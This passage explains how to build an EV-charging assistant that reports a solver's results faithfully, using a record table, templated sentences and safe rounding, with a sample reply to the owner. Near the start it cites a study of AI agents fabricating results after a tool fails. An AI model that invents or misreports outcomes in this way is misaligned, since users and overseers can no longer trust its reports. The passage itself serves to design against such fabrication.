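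All of this is general, so the developer of an assistant has to turn it into specific instructions. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* suggests that developers often miss this step. The researchers read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found no instructions in any of them for handling a tool's error or unusable result.

### A record for the car, and a reply

An assistant for the car could combine several of these safeguards. Code would build a record from the solver's output, show a short version beside the chat and insert the numbers into the reply. The assistant would use fixed sentences for the status and any changed requirement, and the language model would phrase the reason and the question to the owner.

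| Field | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Status | No plan exists (proved) | Run with every constraint |
| Requests | At least 40 kWh by morning; at most £5.00; both hard | Formulation, confirmed by the owner |
| Fixed facts | Up to 28 kWh at 10p per kWh; up to 42 kWh at 30p per kWh | Charger and tariff |
| Conflict | 40 kWh charge, £5.00 budget, 28 kWh cheap-hours limit | Deletion filter |
| Other conflicts | None | Dropping any one of the three makes a plan possible |
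| Repair: budget | Raise by £1.40, to £6.40 | Run without the budget |
| Repair: charge | Cut by 4.67 kWh, to 35.33 kWh | Run for the largest charge £5 can buy |
| Repair: cheap hours | Add 7 kWh, or one hour; not available tonight | Run for the smallest workable increase |
| Units | Pence and kWh in the solver; pounds and kWh in the reply | Formulation |
| Requirements relaxed | None | Comparison of the request with the formulation |
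| Charging scheduled | None | Charger's own record |

The code must also round in the safe direction. It can shorten 35.33 kWh to 35.3, but 35.4 kWh would cost £5.02 and exceed the budget. The last row is there because an owner who reads about two possible plans and then goes to bed might assume one of them will happen.

A reply built from this record could read:

> A full charge isn't possible for £5 tonight. The car can take 28 kWh at the cheap rate, and the other 12 kWh would bring the bill to £6.40. You could pay £1.40 more for the full 40 kWh, or stay within £5 and get about 35.3 kWh. I haven't scheduled any charging yet. Which would you prefer?

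The opening sentence and the scheduling sentence are templates that the code selects based on the status and the charger's record. The code also subtracts 28 from 40 to get the 12 kWh, so that the language model does no arithmetic. The reply doesn't mention the extra cheap hour because the owner can't get one tonight, but the card beside the chat can still list it.

If the owner chooses to stay within £5, the solver's plan takes 28 kWh in the cheap hours and 7.33 kWh in the expensive ones. The validator checks this plan against the new target, and the charger accepts it. The record now lists one relaxed requirement, the charge, reduced from 40 to 35.33 kWh with the owner's agreement. Whenever that field isn't empty, the code adds a fixed sentence about the change, and the language model can't remove it:

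> Your car will charge tonight for £5.00. It will get 35.3 kWh, which is 4.7 kWh less than you first asked for.

The owner already knows about the missing 4.7 kWh, but the person who drives the car in the morning may read only this last message.
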